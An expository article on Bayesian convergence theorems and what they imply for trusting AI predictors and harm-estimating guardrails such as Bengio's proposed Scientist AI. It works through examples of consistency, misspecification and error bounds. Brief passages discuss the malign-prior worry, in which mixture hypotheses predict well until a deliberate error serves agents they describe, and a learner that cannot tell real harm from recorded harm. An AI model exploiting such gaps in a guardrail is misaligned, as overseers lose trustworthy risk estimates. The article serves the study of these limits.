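# Convergence guarantees for Bayesian learning and what they imply for the safety of general AI

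## What convergence means and what a guarantee claims

Bayesian learning is a method for revising beliefs as data come in. The learner starts with a set of candidate descriptions of how its data arise and gives each a weight. After every observation, it raises the weight of the candidates that made the observation likely and lowers the weight of the rest. Since the mid-twentieth century, mathematicians have proved convergence guarantees, which are theorems that, under stated conditions, the learner comes to favour the correct description, or at least to predict as well as the correct description does.

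Convergence guarantees have attracted researchers in AI safety, the field concerned with preventing harm from advanced AI systems, because they may offer a way to trust a machine without testing it in every situation. If a system's answers are Bayesian predictions, and Bayesian predictions approach the truth, then perhaps the answers deserve trust. How far this reasoning holds depends on what each guarantee claims and how much a working machine differs from an ideal Bayesian learner.

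### A small update

An inspector receives a large shipment of components and does not know how often they are faulty. She considers three possible fault rates (10%, 30% and 50%), which make up her hypothesis class. Based on past dealings with the supplier, she gives these rates weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which are her prior. She then tests three components and finds the first faulty, the second sound and the third faulty.

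The probability that a hypothesis assigns to that sequence is called the hypothesis's likelihood. For a fault rate of 10%, the likelihood is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.009. Each hypothesis's posterior is its prior times its likelihood, divided by the sum of these products over all hypotheses so that the weights again sum to one.

| Fault rate | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
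| 10% | 0.50 | 0.009 | 0.0045 | 0.093 |
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.063 | 0.0189 | 0.390 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.125 | 0.0250 | 0.517 |

To predict whether the next component will be faulty, she averages the three fault rates, weighting each by its posterior probability. This average, called the posterior predictive, is about 38.5%, up from 24% before the tests. If the true rate is 30%, a small sample has misled her into favouring 50%. A convergence guarantee concerns what will happen if she keeps testing.

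Her calculation treats the components as independent observations from one unchanging distribution. In text, conversations and markets, however, each observation depends on earlier ones. The same arithmetic applies, with each hypothesis now giving a probability for the next observation given all the earlier ones, but the proofs change considerably.

The label "Bayesian-style" covers learners that differ greatly in scale. The inspector does exact updating, which is feasible when the hypotheses are few and simple. The mixture over all programs that Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s is at the other extreme. Every program that could generate the data counts as a hypothesis, shorter programs receive more weight, and no computer can carry out the full calculation. Neural networks trained to approximate a posterior fall between the two. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio,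 Cohen and colleagues, 2024) lists the efficient estimation of posteriors as an open problem and proposes amortized inference as a plausible answer. In amortized inference, a network learns to output approximate posterior probabilities directly, without a fresh calculation of the posterior for each question. Such a network need not multiply priors by likelihoods at all, so theorems about exact updating apply to it only as far as its outputs match those of the exact calculation.

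### Kinds of guarantee

Suppose a learner answers one question a day and errs on day t with probability 1/t, independently of other days. By day 10,000 the chance of an error is one in ten thousand, and it keeps falling towards zero. Convergence in probability requires only that this daily chance approach zero, so the learner satisfies it. Yet the errors never stop. The chance of at least one error between day 10,001 and day 20,000 is exactly one half, and so is the chance of at least one between day 1,000,001 and day 2,000,000.

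Almost-sure convergence rules out this pattern. It means that, with probability one, the learner's error eventually falls below any positive threshold and stays there. So a learner whose answers are either right or wrong eventually stops making mistakes. Exceptions are possible, just as a fair coin could land heads forever, but together they have probability zero.

If the chance of an error on day t were 1/t² instead, the expected number of errors over all time would be about 1.64, and the mistakes would almost surely stop. A finite bound on total expected error is therefore a stronger claim. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* calls this "convergence in mean sum" and notes that it implies convergence with probability one, which is rapid if the bound is of reasonable size. But the bound doesn't limit when the errors happen. Suppose total expected error, by some measure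 of the gap between the learner's prediction and the true probability, cannot exceed 7. Then at most 700 days can have an expected error above 0.01, and these can be any 700 days, including some in the distant future. That is a good result for a spam filter, but where a single mistake could be catastrophic, the timing matters as much as the total.

A high-probability bound fixes a small failure chance δ in advance and holds with probability at least 1 − δ. It is most useful when it includes a sample size. For instance, after 10,000 independent tests, the observed share of faulty components lies within 1.7 percentage points of the true rate with probability at least 99%. A buyer can judge this claim from the number of tests, the margin and the chance that the margin fails.

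It matters whether the 99% applies to each moment separately or to the whole run. A system that faces 1,000 checks, each reliable with probability 99%, may fail ten of them on average. A bound that covers all times at once leaves a 1% chance of any failure during the run, which is closer to what a machine in continuous use requires. The bounds that Bengio and colleagues derive for dependent data cover the whole run.

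Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors*, compare several of these guarantees for the same Bayesian learner. The crudest way to convert an average guarantee into a high-probability one turns an expected total error of 7 into a total of at most 700 with probability 99%, so they seek a tighter bound. They also point out that nobody can calculate the learner's current error without knowing the true process, which the learner is still trying to discover. They construct upper limits on the error from the observations instead. These limits also depend on the prior weight of the true hypothesis, which is usually unknown too, unless the class is finite and every hypothesis starts with equal weight.

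### Some N, or 10,000

An asymptotic guarantee, such as "there is some N after which the learner is right", describes the limit of endless data and doesn't give a value for N. A finite-sample guarantee, such as "after 10,000 observations the learner is right with probability 99%", specifies the amount of data, so someone can act on it.

The main result for independent data in the 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues is asymptotic. They prove that after some number of observations, N, the true hypothesis has the largest posterior weight, but they state that they do not address the rate of convergence for this result. N also depends on which data happen to be drawn, so two learners facing the same world can have very different values of N. Nothing observable happens when a learner reaches N, so an engineer with 10,000 observations cannot tell whether the learner passed that point long ago or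 is still far from it.

How large N tends to be depends on how much the competing hypotheses differ, and the standard measure of that is the KL divergence. Let the true fault rate be 30%. Each faulty component multiplies the odds of the 30% hypothesis against the 50% hypothesis by 0.3/0.5, and each sound one multiplies them by 0.7/0.5. Taking logarithms and averaging at the true frequencies gives

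0.3 ln(0.3/0.5) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) ≈ 0.082.

This is the KL divergence of the 50% hypothesis from the truth, which is the average amount per observation by which the log-likelihood under the true distribution exceeds the log-likelihood under the hypothesis. For a true distribution p and an alternative q, it is the sum of p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x)) over all possible observations x. It is zero only when p and q are identical, and swapping them usually changes its value.

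From even odds, an average gain of 0.082 per observation gives the true hypothesis a lead of 100 to 1 after about 56 observations. If the rival is 30.1% instead of 50%, the divergence drops to roughly 0.0000024, and the same lead takes about 1.9 million observations. The asymptotic statement is the same in both cases. It is still worth having, because a learner without this guarantee might stay wrong even with unlimited data, but it does not show when a system is ready for use.

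### Identifying the truth and predicting as well as it does

The inspector who cannot separate 30% from 30.1% can still predict the next component well, because her forecast will be off by at most a tenth of a percentage point. Her case illustrates the difference between posterior consistency and merging. Posterior consistency means that the posterior concentrates on the true hypothesis, or on ever smaller neighbourhoods of it, as data accumulate. Merging means that the learner's predictions approach those of the true process, whether or not the learner identifies the true hypothesis.

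Merging can succeed even when identification is impossible. If two hypotheses assign the same probability to everything the learner will ever observe, the learner's data cannot distinguish them, but which one is true makes no difference to predicting those observations.

However, a learner can predict the next observation well and still be unable to predict the long run. If it is still divided between the 30% and 30.1% hypotheses, its probability that the next component is faulty will be almost exactly right. But it can't tell whether the long-run share of faulty components will exceed 30.05%, because that is practically impossible under the first hypothesis and practically certain under the second. Safety questions are often about the long run, since they concern where a course of action eventually leads. A theorem about the next observation may therefore fall well short of what a safety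 argument needs.

### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

So far we have assumed that the true fault rate is one of the three on the inspector's list. This is an instance of realizability, the assumption that the true data-generating process is in the hypothesis class and has positive prior weight. The case where no hypothesis in the class is true is called misspecification.

Suppose the true rate is 40%. Measured by KL divergence, the 50% hypothesis is slightly closer to the truth than the 30% hypothesis (0.0201 against 0.0226), so as data accumulate the posterior concentrates on 50% and stays there. The inspector becomes practically certain of a false hypothesis. This happens slowly, because the advantage is only 0.0024 per observation. After 10,000 tests, the 30% hypothesis would still be ahead in more than a quarter of runs. Bengio and colleagues describe this pattern for independent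 data in general: the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest divergence from the truth. Those hypotheses may still be too inaccurate for the decision at hand.

One response is to make the hypothesis class enormous. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) does this for the Scientist AI, a proposed system that would estimate the probability of statements about the world without pursuing goals of its own. The paper lists realizability as a requirement and defends it by the breadth of the hypotheses, which are causal models expressed in natural language, mathematics and computer code of unrestricted length.

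Breadth makes it more plausible that the class contains the truth, but it does not give the truth much weight. The weights must sum to one, and a prior that favours short descriptions leaves very little for long ones. A true hypothesis that starts at odds of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ to 1 against a simpler rival can reach even odds in about 8,400 observations if its average gain is 0.082 per observation. If the average gain is 0.0000024, it needs around 290 million.

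### From the ideal learner to a safe machine

We could trust a powerful system built on such a learner only if the ideal posterior approaches the truth, the actual machine approaches the ideal posterior, and accurate prediction leads to safe behaviour. The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues uses separate symbols for the true process (P*), the exact posterior after n observations (Pₙ), and the trained network whose answers people would receive (Q), which makes the gaps between them easy to see.

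The classical consistency theorems relate Pₙ to P*. They assume realizability or a similar condition, and data that are informative enough about the world. Bengio and colleagues accept that Pₙ can be wrong because of misspecification, too little data or a bad prior. Their safety theorem therefore measures danger using the probabilities Pₙ assigns, and leaves open whether those probabilities reflect the hazards that matter.

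Computation limits how closely Q approximates Pₙ. Bengio, in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, sees this as an advantage because more computing power can bring estimates closer to the true posterior without more data, and so could make a system safer. For the Scientist AI, though, the convergence of Q to Pₙ is an assumption, roughly that as training continues, the share of deployment questions on which Q differs from Pₙ by more than a shrinking margin goes to zero. This convergence in probability across questions allows large errors on rare questions at any finite stage of training. Corrections for finite data and finite computation are outside the paper's scope.

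Shortfalls in these two links can add up, and fixing one does not fix the other. Suppose a guardrail blocks any proposed action whose estimated probability of harm exceeds 1%. An action has a true harm probability of 6%, but the exact posterior, given the data so far, puts it at 3%. The network reports 0.5%, so the guardrail allows the action. More computation could bring the network's estimate up to 3%, which is enough to block this action but still half the true risk. More data could bring the exact posterior to 6% without making the network's estimate any more accurate.

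Even a network that output 6% would not be enough to ensure safe behaviour. Someone still has to define harm, choose the threshold and decide what the predictions are for. Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate misuse and the safety of agents that others might build on top of the predictor from their guarantee. Using a prediction can also change what it describes, as when a published price forecast moves the market. When a learner acts, its actions determine which data it sees, so it can predict the results of its usual actions perfectly but still be unable to predict the results of actions it has never tried.

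## Proofs for independent data

Convergence of the exact posterior to the truth is easiest to prove for independent data. The American mathematician Joseph Doob proved the first general consistency theorem for this case in 1949. Later work extended the guarantee to truths his theorem does not cover, and found cases where a Bayesian learner does not converge to the truth.

### Doob's theorem

Doob's theorem assumes that a hypothesis θ is drawn at random from the learner's own prior, and that the observations are then drawn independently from the distribution that θ describes. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) gives the full statement. Different hypotheses must describe different distributions (identifiability). The theorem also needs some very general technical conditions, namely that the data and the hypotheses lie in Borel subsets of complete separable metric spaces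 and that the probabilities vary measurably with θ. Under these conditions, with probability one over the draws of θ and the data, the posterior weight of every neighbourhood of the true θ converges to 1. The posterior average of any numerical function of θ also converges to the function's true value, provided that the function's average absolute value under the prior is finite.

The proof starts from the fact that a Bayesian learner cannot expect her beliefs to move in any particular direction. After three tests, the inspector gives the 50% fault rate a weight of 0.517. This weight rises to 0.671 if the fourth component is faulty and falls to 0.420 if it is sound. She gives these outcomes probabilities of 38.5% and 61.5%, so the expected new weight is again 0.517. A sequence whose expected next value always equals its present value is called a martingale. If a martingale stays between fixed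 limits, as a probability must, it converges almost surely.

The weight could still converge to a wrong value. But by the strong law of large numbers, the frequency of each event in an infinite run of observations matches its true probability. The frequencies therefore determine the true distribution, which determines θ by identifiability. The martingale converges to the probability of each hypothesis given all the data. Because the data determine θ, this limit is 1 for any set of hypotheses that contains the truth and 0 for any set that does not. Most of Miller's proof deals with the technical point that the rule for recovering θ from infinite data is a measurable function.

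### Exceptions with zero prior weight

In Doob's theorem, "with probability one" covers the draw of the hypothesis from the prior as well as the draw of the data. The theorem therefore guarantees consistency only on some set of hypotheses with total prior weight one. For example, it applies to a learner who puts all her prior weight on a single hypothesis, but she will never learn the truth if that hypothesis is false.

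Miller accepts that the theorem is of little use with a badly chosen prior, but argues that a good prior can make the exceptions very rare. In a model with finitely many real parameters, for instance, the set of exceptions has zero volume if the prior density is positive everywhere. He concedes that we cannot tell from the theorem whether any particular hypothesis is an exception. In infinite-dimensional classes, the exceptions can form a very large set even when the prior seems sensible.

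David Freedman observed in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case* (1963) that how much this matters depends on where the prior comes from. If a random mechanism with known probabilities selects the parameter, Doob's result is completely satisfactory. If the parameter is fixed but unknown, and the statistician chose the prior for convenience, she needs to know which true parameter values her method works for. The designer of an AI system is in the second position, because the actual world was not drawn from the system's prior.

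The difficulty disappears when the class is countable, meaning its members can be listed, as all finite computer programs can. The exceptions form a set of total weight zero, so a hypothesis with positive weight cannot be one of them. Bengio and colleagues use this argument in their 2024 paper to prove Proposition 3.1, which states that the posterior weight of the truth almost surely converges to 1 if the data are independent, the class is a countable set of distinct distributions, and the truth has positive prior weight. They then show that the truth eventually has the largest posterior weight, because no other hypothesis can have more once the truth's weight passes one half.

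Countability is a mild restriction for a learner that runs on a computer, but the list must also contain the exact truth. Most real numbers have no finite description, so a list of programs will miss most possible fault rates, even though it contains rates arbitrarily close to them.

### How fast the truth gains

Doob's argument gives no rate, but a direct calculation does when the truth faces a single rival. The posterior odds equal the prior odds multiplied by one likelihood ratio per observation. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

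log posterior odds = log prior odds + the sum over observations of ln(p(x)/q(x)),

where p is the true distribution and q is the rival. On average each term equals the KL divergence of q from p, so the log odds grow by that amount per observation.

Take a fair coin and a rival hypothesis that the probability of heads is 0.6. The average gain per flip is

0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.0204.

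Suppose the prior odds are 1,000 to 1 against the fair coin and we want odds of 99 to 1 in its favour. The log odds must rise by ln 1,000 + ln 99, or about 11.50, which takes about 564 flips on average. About 338 of these only make up for the prior. A prior a thousand times worse would add another 338, so the number of extra flips grows only with the logarithm of the prior odds against the fair coin.

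Individual runs vary widely around this average. Each flip's contribution has a standard deviation of about 0.203, ten times its mean. After 564 flips, the rival is still ahead in about one run in six, and it takes about 1,440 flips before 99% of runs have odds of 99 to 1 or better.

With infinitely many rival theories, some may be so close to the true one that no single convergence rate holds for all of them. Bengio and colleagues note that the central limit theorem would give rates if the variance of the gain per observation had the same bound for every rival. Their Proposition 3.1 holds without such a bound, even when some variances are infinite.

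### Classes too large to list

If the fault rate can be any number between 0 and 1, a typical prior gives each rate zero weight. At best, the posterior concentrates on ever smaller neighbourhoods of the truth. In 1965 Lorraine Schwartz published conditions that guarantee this for a specified truth. Kleijn (2016) states them for a neighbourhood U of the true distribution P₀ in *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits*.

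One condition is that statistical tests can tell P₀ from the distributions outside U. As data accumulate, the chance of rejecting P₀ when it is true must go to zero, and so must the largest chance of accepting it when the true distribution lies outside U. The other condition is that, for every δ > 0, the prior gives positive total weight to the hypotheses whose KL divergence from P₀ is less than δ. If both conditions hold, the posterior weight of U almost surely converges to 1.

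Choi and Ramamoorthi (2008), in *Remarks on consistency of posterior distributions*, explain why by writing the posterior weight of everything outside U as a fraction, with each likelihood divided by the likelihood under P₀. The denominator sums these ratios over the whole class, weighted by the prior. Hypotheses within δ of the truth lose only about δ per observation in log-likelihood, so they keep the denominator from shrinking at any fixed exponential rate. The testing condition makes the numerator shrink at a fixed exponential rate, so the fraction goes to zero exponentially fast.

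The result also depends on what counts as a neighbourhood. If distributions count as close when they nearly agree on finitely many chosen averages, suitable tests always exist and the KL condition is enough. Forecasting one specified kind of harm requires only this kind of closeness. If the distributions must nearly agree on all events at once, the KL condition is not enough in general. The usual extra requirement, stated roughly in *Consistency of Bayes estimators of a binary regression function*, is that the prior must not be overly diffuse, because that can lead to overfitting.

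### Convergence to a false hypothesis

Freedman proved in the 1960s that positive prior weight in every ordinary neighbourhood of the truth is not enough to guarantee that a learner converges to the truth. A small numerical version of the construction that Kleijn describes shows why.

Suppose the observations are positive integers, and the true distribution P₀ gives each integer n a probability of 1/2ⁿ. The learner puts half her prior weight on a false distribution Q, which gives 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 1/3, 2/9 and 4/27, with each later probability two-thirds of the one before. She divides the other half among distributions P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on. Each Pₘ is the true distribution with the outcome m removed and the other probabilities scaled up to sum to one. P₀ gives 20 a probability of about one in a million, so P₂₀ is almost identical to P₀, and later distributions in the sequence are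 closer still. Every neighbourhood of the truth therefore has positive prior weight.

Eventually, however, the number m appears in the data. Pₘ gives this probability zero, so the posterior weight of Pₘ drops to zero and stays there. At any moment, infinitely many later members of the sequence are still consistent with the data, and they fit it much better than Q does. Whether their posterior weight comes to exceed Q's depends on their prior weight.

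Let the prior weight of Pₘ be proportional to e^(−4^m). The KL divergence of Q from the truth is about 0.118, so after 1,000 observations the good hypotheses typically have a likelihood advantage over Q of around e^118. By then the smallest integer that has not appeared is typically about 10, and the prior weight of P₁₀ is roughly e^(−1,048,576). The exponent of the likelihood advantage grows in proportion to n, but the exponent of the prior disadvantage grows almost as fast as n². The posterior weight of Q therefore almost surely converges to 1, so the learner becomes certain of a false hypothesis.

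Schwartz's KL condition fails here because each Pₘ gives zero probability to an outcome that can happen, which makes its KL divergence from the truth infinite, however rare the outcome is. If the prior weights only halved from each Pₘ to the next, the condition would still fail, but the learner would converge to the truth. The condition is therefore sufficient for convergence but not necessary.

The prior in this example gives no weight to the true distribution itself, so realizability fails in the strict sense. This is normal in a class as large as all distributions on the integers, because a prior can give positive weight to only countably many of them. Freedman's priors still put weight near every such distribution, so a statistician might well regard them as ruling nothing out.

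Some critics of Freedman's 1963 example objected that nobody could build the harmful prior without knowing the truth. Freedman replied in 1965 with a theorem about all pairs of a truth and a prior on this class. It shows that the posterior never settles except on a meagre set of pairs, which is a set that is negligible in a topological sense. For pairs outside it, the expected posterior weight of every non-empty open set of distributions comes arbitrarily close to 1 infinitely often as data accumulate. The meagre set contains every pair for which the posterior is consistent, along with pairs like the one in the integer example, where the posterior settles on a false distribution. A meagre set can have probability one, so the theorem doesn't imply that the priors statisticians use will usually fail.

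*On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1986) showed that Bayesian learning can fail in a much more ordinary problem, estimating the centre of a symmetric error distribution of unknown shape. The paper used a normal prior for the centre and a Dirichlet process for the shape. A Dirichlet process is a standard prior over whole distributions, specified by a best guess H and a number α that sets how many observations the guess counts as. For some error distributions centred on 0, the posterior concentrates around two wrong values, +γ and −γ (*Rates of Convergence of Generalised Variational Inference Posteriors under Prior Misspecification*, 2025). Until then, according to *The semiparametric Bernstein-von Mises theorem for models with symmetric error* (2015), statisticians had believed that most priors work well, apart from a few abnormal examples.

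An even simpler failure arises when the learner also has to estimate the concentration parameter α, as Linero shows in *A Simple Example of Bayesian Nonparametric Inconsistency* (2026). Any distribution drawn from a Dirichlet process is discrete, so the model predicts that some values will repeat. Continuous measurements never repeat exactly, and under the model the absence of repeats is evidence for a large α, which moves the posterior towards the base distribution H. If the prior on α has an exponential tail, the posterior converges to a fixed mixture of H and the truth, with about 32% of H when the prior density is e^(−α). The posterior converges to H itself under a heavier-tailed half-Cauchy prior and to the truth under a lighter-tailed half-normal prior.

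### Choosing a suitable prior

Kleijn replies to the counterexamples that Doob's theorem leaves out a condition on the prior, and that Schwartz had already found such a condition when Freedman's 1965 theorem appeared. Many priors do give consistency. For data on the integers, Freedman and Diaconis (1983), in *On Inconsistent Bayes Estimates in the Discrete Case*, obtain it with tail-free priors, which build up a distribution in independent stages. For a die with a fixed number of sides, *On the Uniform Consistency of Bayes Estimates for Multinomial Probabilities* (1990) gives bounds that hold for every possible sequence of throws. The bounds apply to any group of learners whose priors put uniformly positive weight on all reasonable subsets of the possible probabilities.

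Freedman and Diaconis also show that mixing a tail-free prior with a point mass, meaning extra weight on a single distribution, can make the posterior inconsistent. A statistician might want to add such a mass to protect a truth that her prior handles badly, but according to *Nonparametric Bayesian Classification*, this can destroy consistency for other truths.

Kleijn's reply is correct, but anyone who relies on it in a safety argument has to show that the prior is suitable for every truth that might hold. The learner cannot detect a mistake from the posterior alone. In the integer example, the posterior narrows around Q just as it would around the truth, and she would notice the error only by comparing Q's predictions with the observed frequencies.

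### Smooth models and neural networks

When a fixed number of real parameters describes every hypothesis, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem gives the posterior's shape as well as its limit. As Bengio and colleagues summarise it, under smoothness and nondegeneracy conditions the posterior approaches a normal distribution whose inverse covariance is n times the Fisher information. The Fisher information, I, measures how sharply the KL divergence rises as a parameter moves away from its true value; a small step h raises the divergence by about ½Ih² per observation.

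If the true fault rate is 30%, I is 1/(0.3 × 0.7), or about 4.76. After 10,000 tests, the inspector's posterior has a standard deviation of about 0.46 percentage points. Her prior barely affects this figure, provided its density is smooth and positive near 30%. In repeated experiments, her 95% interval would contain the true rate about 95% of the time.

Neural networks violate the conditions of this theorem. If two hidden units swap places along with their connections, the network computes the same function, so different weights can describe the same distribution. If a unit's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights do not affect the network's output. At such points the Fisher information is zero in some directions, and statisticians call the model singular.

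The smallest example is a network with one input x, one linear hidden unit and two weights, a and b. Its output is abx plus random noise. If the true output is pure noise, the network is exactly right whenever a = 0 or b = 0, so the correct weights form a cross in the plane. The posterior concentrates along the whole cross, so no normal distribution centred on a single point can describe it.

If the input and the noise both have variance 1, the singular model's KL divergence from the truth is ½(ab)². With a uniform prior on weights between −1 and 1, about 5.6% of the weights have a divergence below 0.00005. In an ordinary regression with two independent inputs, where the output is ax₁ + bx₂ plus noise, the divergence is ½(a² + b²), and only about 0.008% of the weights fall below the same threshold.

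Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory builds on this kind of volume. Let V(ε) be the prior weight of all parameter settings whose KL divergence from the truth is below ε. As ε goes to zero, V(ε) shrinks like ε^λ, apart from logarithmic factors, where λ is called the learning coefficient. In a regular model with d parameters, λ is d/2, but in a singular model it can be much smaller. The network above has λ = 1/2, while the regression has λ = 1.

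A short argument shows that over n independent observations, the learner's expected log-likelihood shortfall relative to the truth is at most nε + ln(1/V(ε)), for any ε. Setting ε = 1/n makes this bound about λ ln n for large n. Watanabe's theory gives the matching result for a single prediction. When the model contains the truth and some regularity conditions hold, the expected KL divergence of the posterior predictive from the truth is about λ/n for large n. The learner's predictions therefore converge to the truth even though the data can never single out one setting of the weights. This result applies to an exact Bayesian posterior over the weights, which ordinary training does not compute.

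The theory also assumes independent data, as Bushnaq emphasises in *From SLT to AIT* (2025). A classifier that has learned from pictures of animals outdoors may have a small average error on such pictures, but the theorem doesn't bound its error on pictures of animals indoors. Strictly, the main theorems describe the limit of infinite data, although Bushnaq reports that they hold fairly well for finite samples in practice.

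Bushnaq derives a different bound that makes no assumption about how the inputs arise. He fixes a reference network and counts only the weight settings whose predictions nearly match it on every possible input, whereas the standard theory requires only a close match on average. The learner's total error then exceeds that of the reference network by at most a small tolerance per observation plus the logarithm of one over the prior probability of those settings. Matching on every input is a much stricter requirement, so this probability may be tiny and the bound loose. Bushnaq leaves open how to estimate it for real networks.

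## Proofs for data that depend on the past

The proofs for independent data do not cover a system that reads text, holds conversations or takes actions. A user's next message, for example, depends on the system's last reply. In their 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues simulate an agent that repeatedly chooses among ten options and learns about their rewards. As the agent's beliefs change, it makes different choices, which changes the distribution of the data it collects. An engineer could recover independence by running one fixed policy many times and sampling from the results at random, but a system that keeps learning while it acts has no fixed policy.

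For dependent data, a hypothesis is a probability distribution over whole infinite sequences. The posterior weights still converge almost surely, because they are martingales. But the second half of Doob's argument fails, because the learner sees only one sequence, and even an infinite sequence may not contain enough information to determine which hypothesis produced it.

### Hypotheses that the data never separate

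Bengio and colleagues construct a simple case with two hypotheses about a sequence of zeros and ones. Suppose that under the true hypothesis the first symbol is a 1 with probability 1%, while under its rival the first symbol is certain to be a 1. Under both, every later symbol is a fair coin flip. A learner starts with a weight of 10% on the truth. If the first symbol happens to be a 1, this weight falls to

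0.1 × 0.01 / (0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9) ≈ 0.11%,

and no later observation can change it. The learner almost certainly believes the wrong hypothesis for ever, and yet its predictions from the second symbol onwards are perfect.

The disagreement can also concern something the learner never observes. One hypothesis might describe when harm occurs, and another when the sensors record harm. As long as the sensors work, both give the same probability to every observation, so no amount of data moves the odds between them from their prior value. Bengio and colleagues warn that we should not expect the learner to favor the first hypothesis, even if nobody ever records harm incorrectly.

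Most guarantees for dependent data therefore concern merging.

### A bound on total error

The main bound follows from one inequality. Write μ for the true process and w for its prior weight. The learner's probability for a sequence, ξ, is the weighted average of the probabilities that all the hypotheses give it. One term of this average is w times the true probability, and no term is negative, so for every sequence

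ξ(x₁…xₙ) ≥ w · μ(x₁…xₙ).

Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, calls this property dominance. Rearranging and taking logarithms gives

ln( μ(x₁…xₙ) / ξ(x₁…xₙ) ) ≤ ln(1/w).

The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its symbols, each given the symbols before it. The left side is therefore a sum with one term per step, ln(μ(xₜ | past)/ξ(xₜ | past)). On average over the symbols that μ might produce next, this term equals the KL divergence of the learner's prediction from the true probabilities at that step. Adding up the steps,

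expected total of the KL divergences over n steps ≤ ln(1/w).

The right side does not contain n, so the bound also holds for an endless run. The derivation doesn't assume that the observations are independent or that the process stays the same over time. The inspector's prior gave a weight of 0.3 to a fault rate of 30%, so if that is the true rate, her total expected KL error over any number of tests is at most ln(1/0.3), or about 1.2.

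This works only if the truth has positive prior weight. In a continuous family, each member has zero prior weight, and under weak regularity conditions the bound grows like ln n, where n is the number of observations, as it does for independent data. The average error per step still goes to zero.

KL divergence is hard to interpret, but it gives a bound on ordinary error. According to *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, the total squared distance between the learner's probabilities and the true ones is at most the total KL divergence. This distance adds up the squared errors for every possible symbol. In a binary sequence, the two errors are always the same size, since a learner whose probability for a 1 is too high by 0.1 has a probability for a 0 that is too low by 0.1. The total squared error on one symbol is therefore at most half the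 total KL divergence.

Suppose the shortest description of the truth takes 100 bits and the prior gives it a weight of w = 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Then ln(1/w) is about 69.3, and the total expected squared error is at most about 34.7. Each step with an error above 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to the total squared error, so the expected number of such steps is less than about 3,470.

That number is an average over possible runs. Crudely converting it to a limit that holds with probability 99% gives about 347,000 steps. Hutter reports a much sharper bound on the total squared Hellinger distance, another measure of the gap between two distributions. The probability that this total exceeds ln(1/w) by more than c is at most e^(−c/2). In a binary sequence, the squared error is never larger than the squared Hellinger distance, so with probability 99% the learner has an error above 0.1 on at most about 7,850 steps.

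None of these figures limits when the errors happen. Suppose a learner has two hypotheses, "always 0" and "0 for the first trillion steps, then always 1", with prior odds of a billion to one in favour of the first. If the second is true, the learner predicts the first trillion symbols perfectly, then gives the correct next symbol a probability of one in a billion. It makes no errors after that. Its total KL error is exactly ln(1/w), about 20.7, all from that one step. The malign-prior argument relies on the same gap. It holds that some hypotheses in a large mixture might predict well until an error would serve the interests of agents they describe.

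For independent data, Hutter states that the expected error at step n is at most ln(1/w)/n, up to a constant factor, which rules out a late failure of this kind. The example of the trillion zeros shows that no general bound of this form holds for dependent data.

Hutter also extends the result to decisions. Suppose each prediction incurs a loss between 0 and 1, depending on what happens, and the learner always chooses the prediction with the lowest expected loss under its own probabilities. Then the square root of its total expected loss exceeds that of an ideal predictor that uses μ by at most √(2 ln(1/w)). For the truth of 100 bits, this is about 11.8. If the ideal predictor's total loss is 10,000, the learner's is at most about 12,500, or 25% more. If the ideal predictor's total is a million, the learner's is at most 2.4% more.

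This guarantee is strong for a learner whose mistakes are all of a similar size, but it protects less well against catastrophes. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 1 and the ideal predictor would have no loss, the bound still allows a total expected loss of about 139. The calculation also assumes that the predictions do not influence the sequence.

### Solomonoff's theorem

In Solomonoff's mixture, every computable process is a hypothesis. The Kolmogorov complexity of a process, K(μ), is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it on a chosen universal machine, which is a computer that can run any program. Hutter gives each process a prior weight of 2^(−K(μ)). These weights add up to no more than one, because the machine accepts only programs in a code where no program is the beginning of another. Putting this weight into the bound gives

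total expected KL error ≤ K(μ) ln 2.

Solomonoff published a version of this theorem for squared error in 1978. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* calls it the key result that justifies using his method on long sequences of low complexity. The bound implies that the learner's predictions almost surely converge to the true probabilities.

The theorem is appealing because it assumes little about the data, only that they come from a computable probability distribution, however the observations depend on one another. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the computability assumption very weak. Hutter argues that a physical system violating it would overturn the Church–Turing thesis, the widely held view that a Turing machine can carry out every effective calculation.

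The prior is also close to the best available. Hutter shows that any other prior with a short computable definition can improve the bound by at most a constant. He adds that for most processes the learner cannot avoid making a number of errors proportional to K(μ), since it has to get the missing information from the data.

The bound's usefulness depends on K(μ). If a process takes a billion bits to describe, the bound on the learner's total squared error is about 347 million. For data from the world at large, nobody knows K(μ), and no general method can compute it. The learner may do much better than the bound, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

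### Agreement about the whole future

The bounds so far concern predictions of the next observation. An inspector can make these well without being able to predict the long-run share of faults. In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published a theorem that covers predictions about the whole future.

Let Q be the true process and P the learner's distribution over sequences. The theorem assumes that Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, which means that every event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. The learner therefore does not rule out anything that could happen. The total variation distance dₙ is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same future event, given the first n observations. Blackwell and Dubins proved that dₙ almost surely goes to zero. This result covers even events that no finite amount of data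 can settle, such as whether a fault will ever occur again.

A learner that gives the truth a weight w > 0 always meets the condition. By dominance, the learner's probability for any event is at least w times the true probability, so it is zero only if the true probability is zero.

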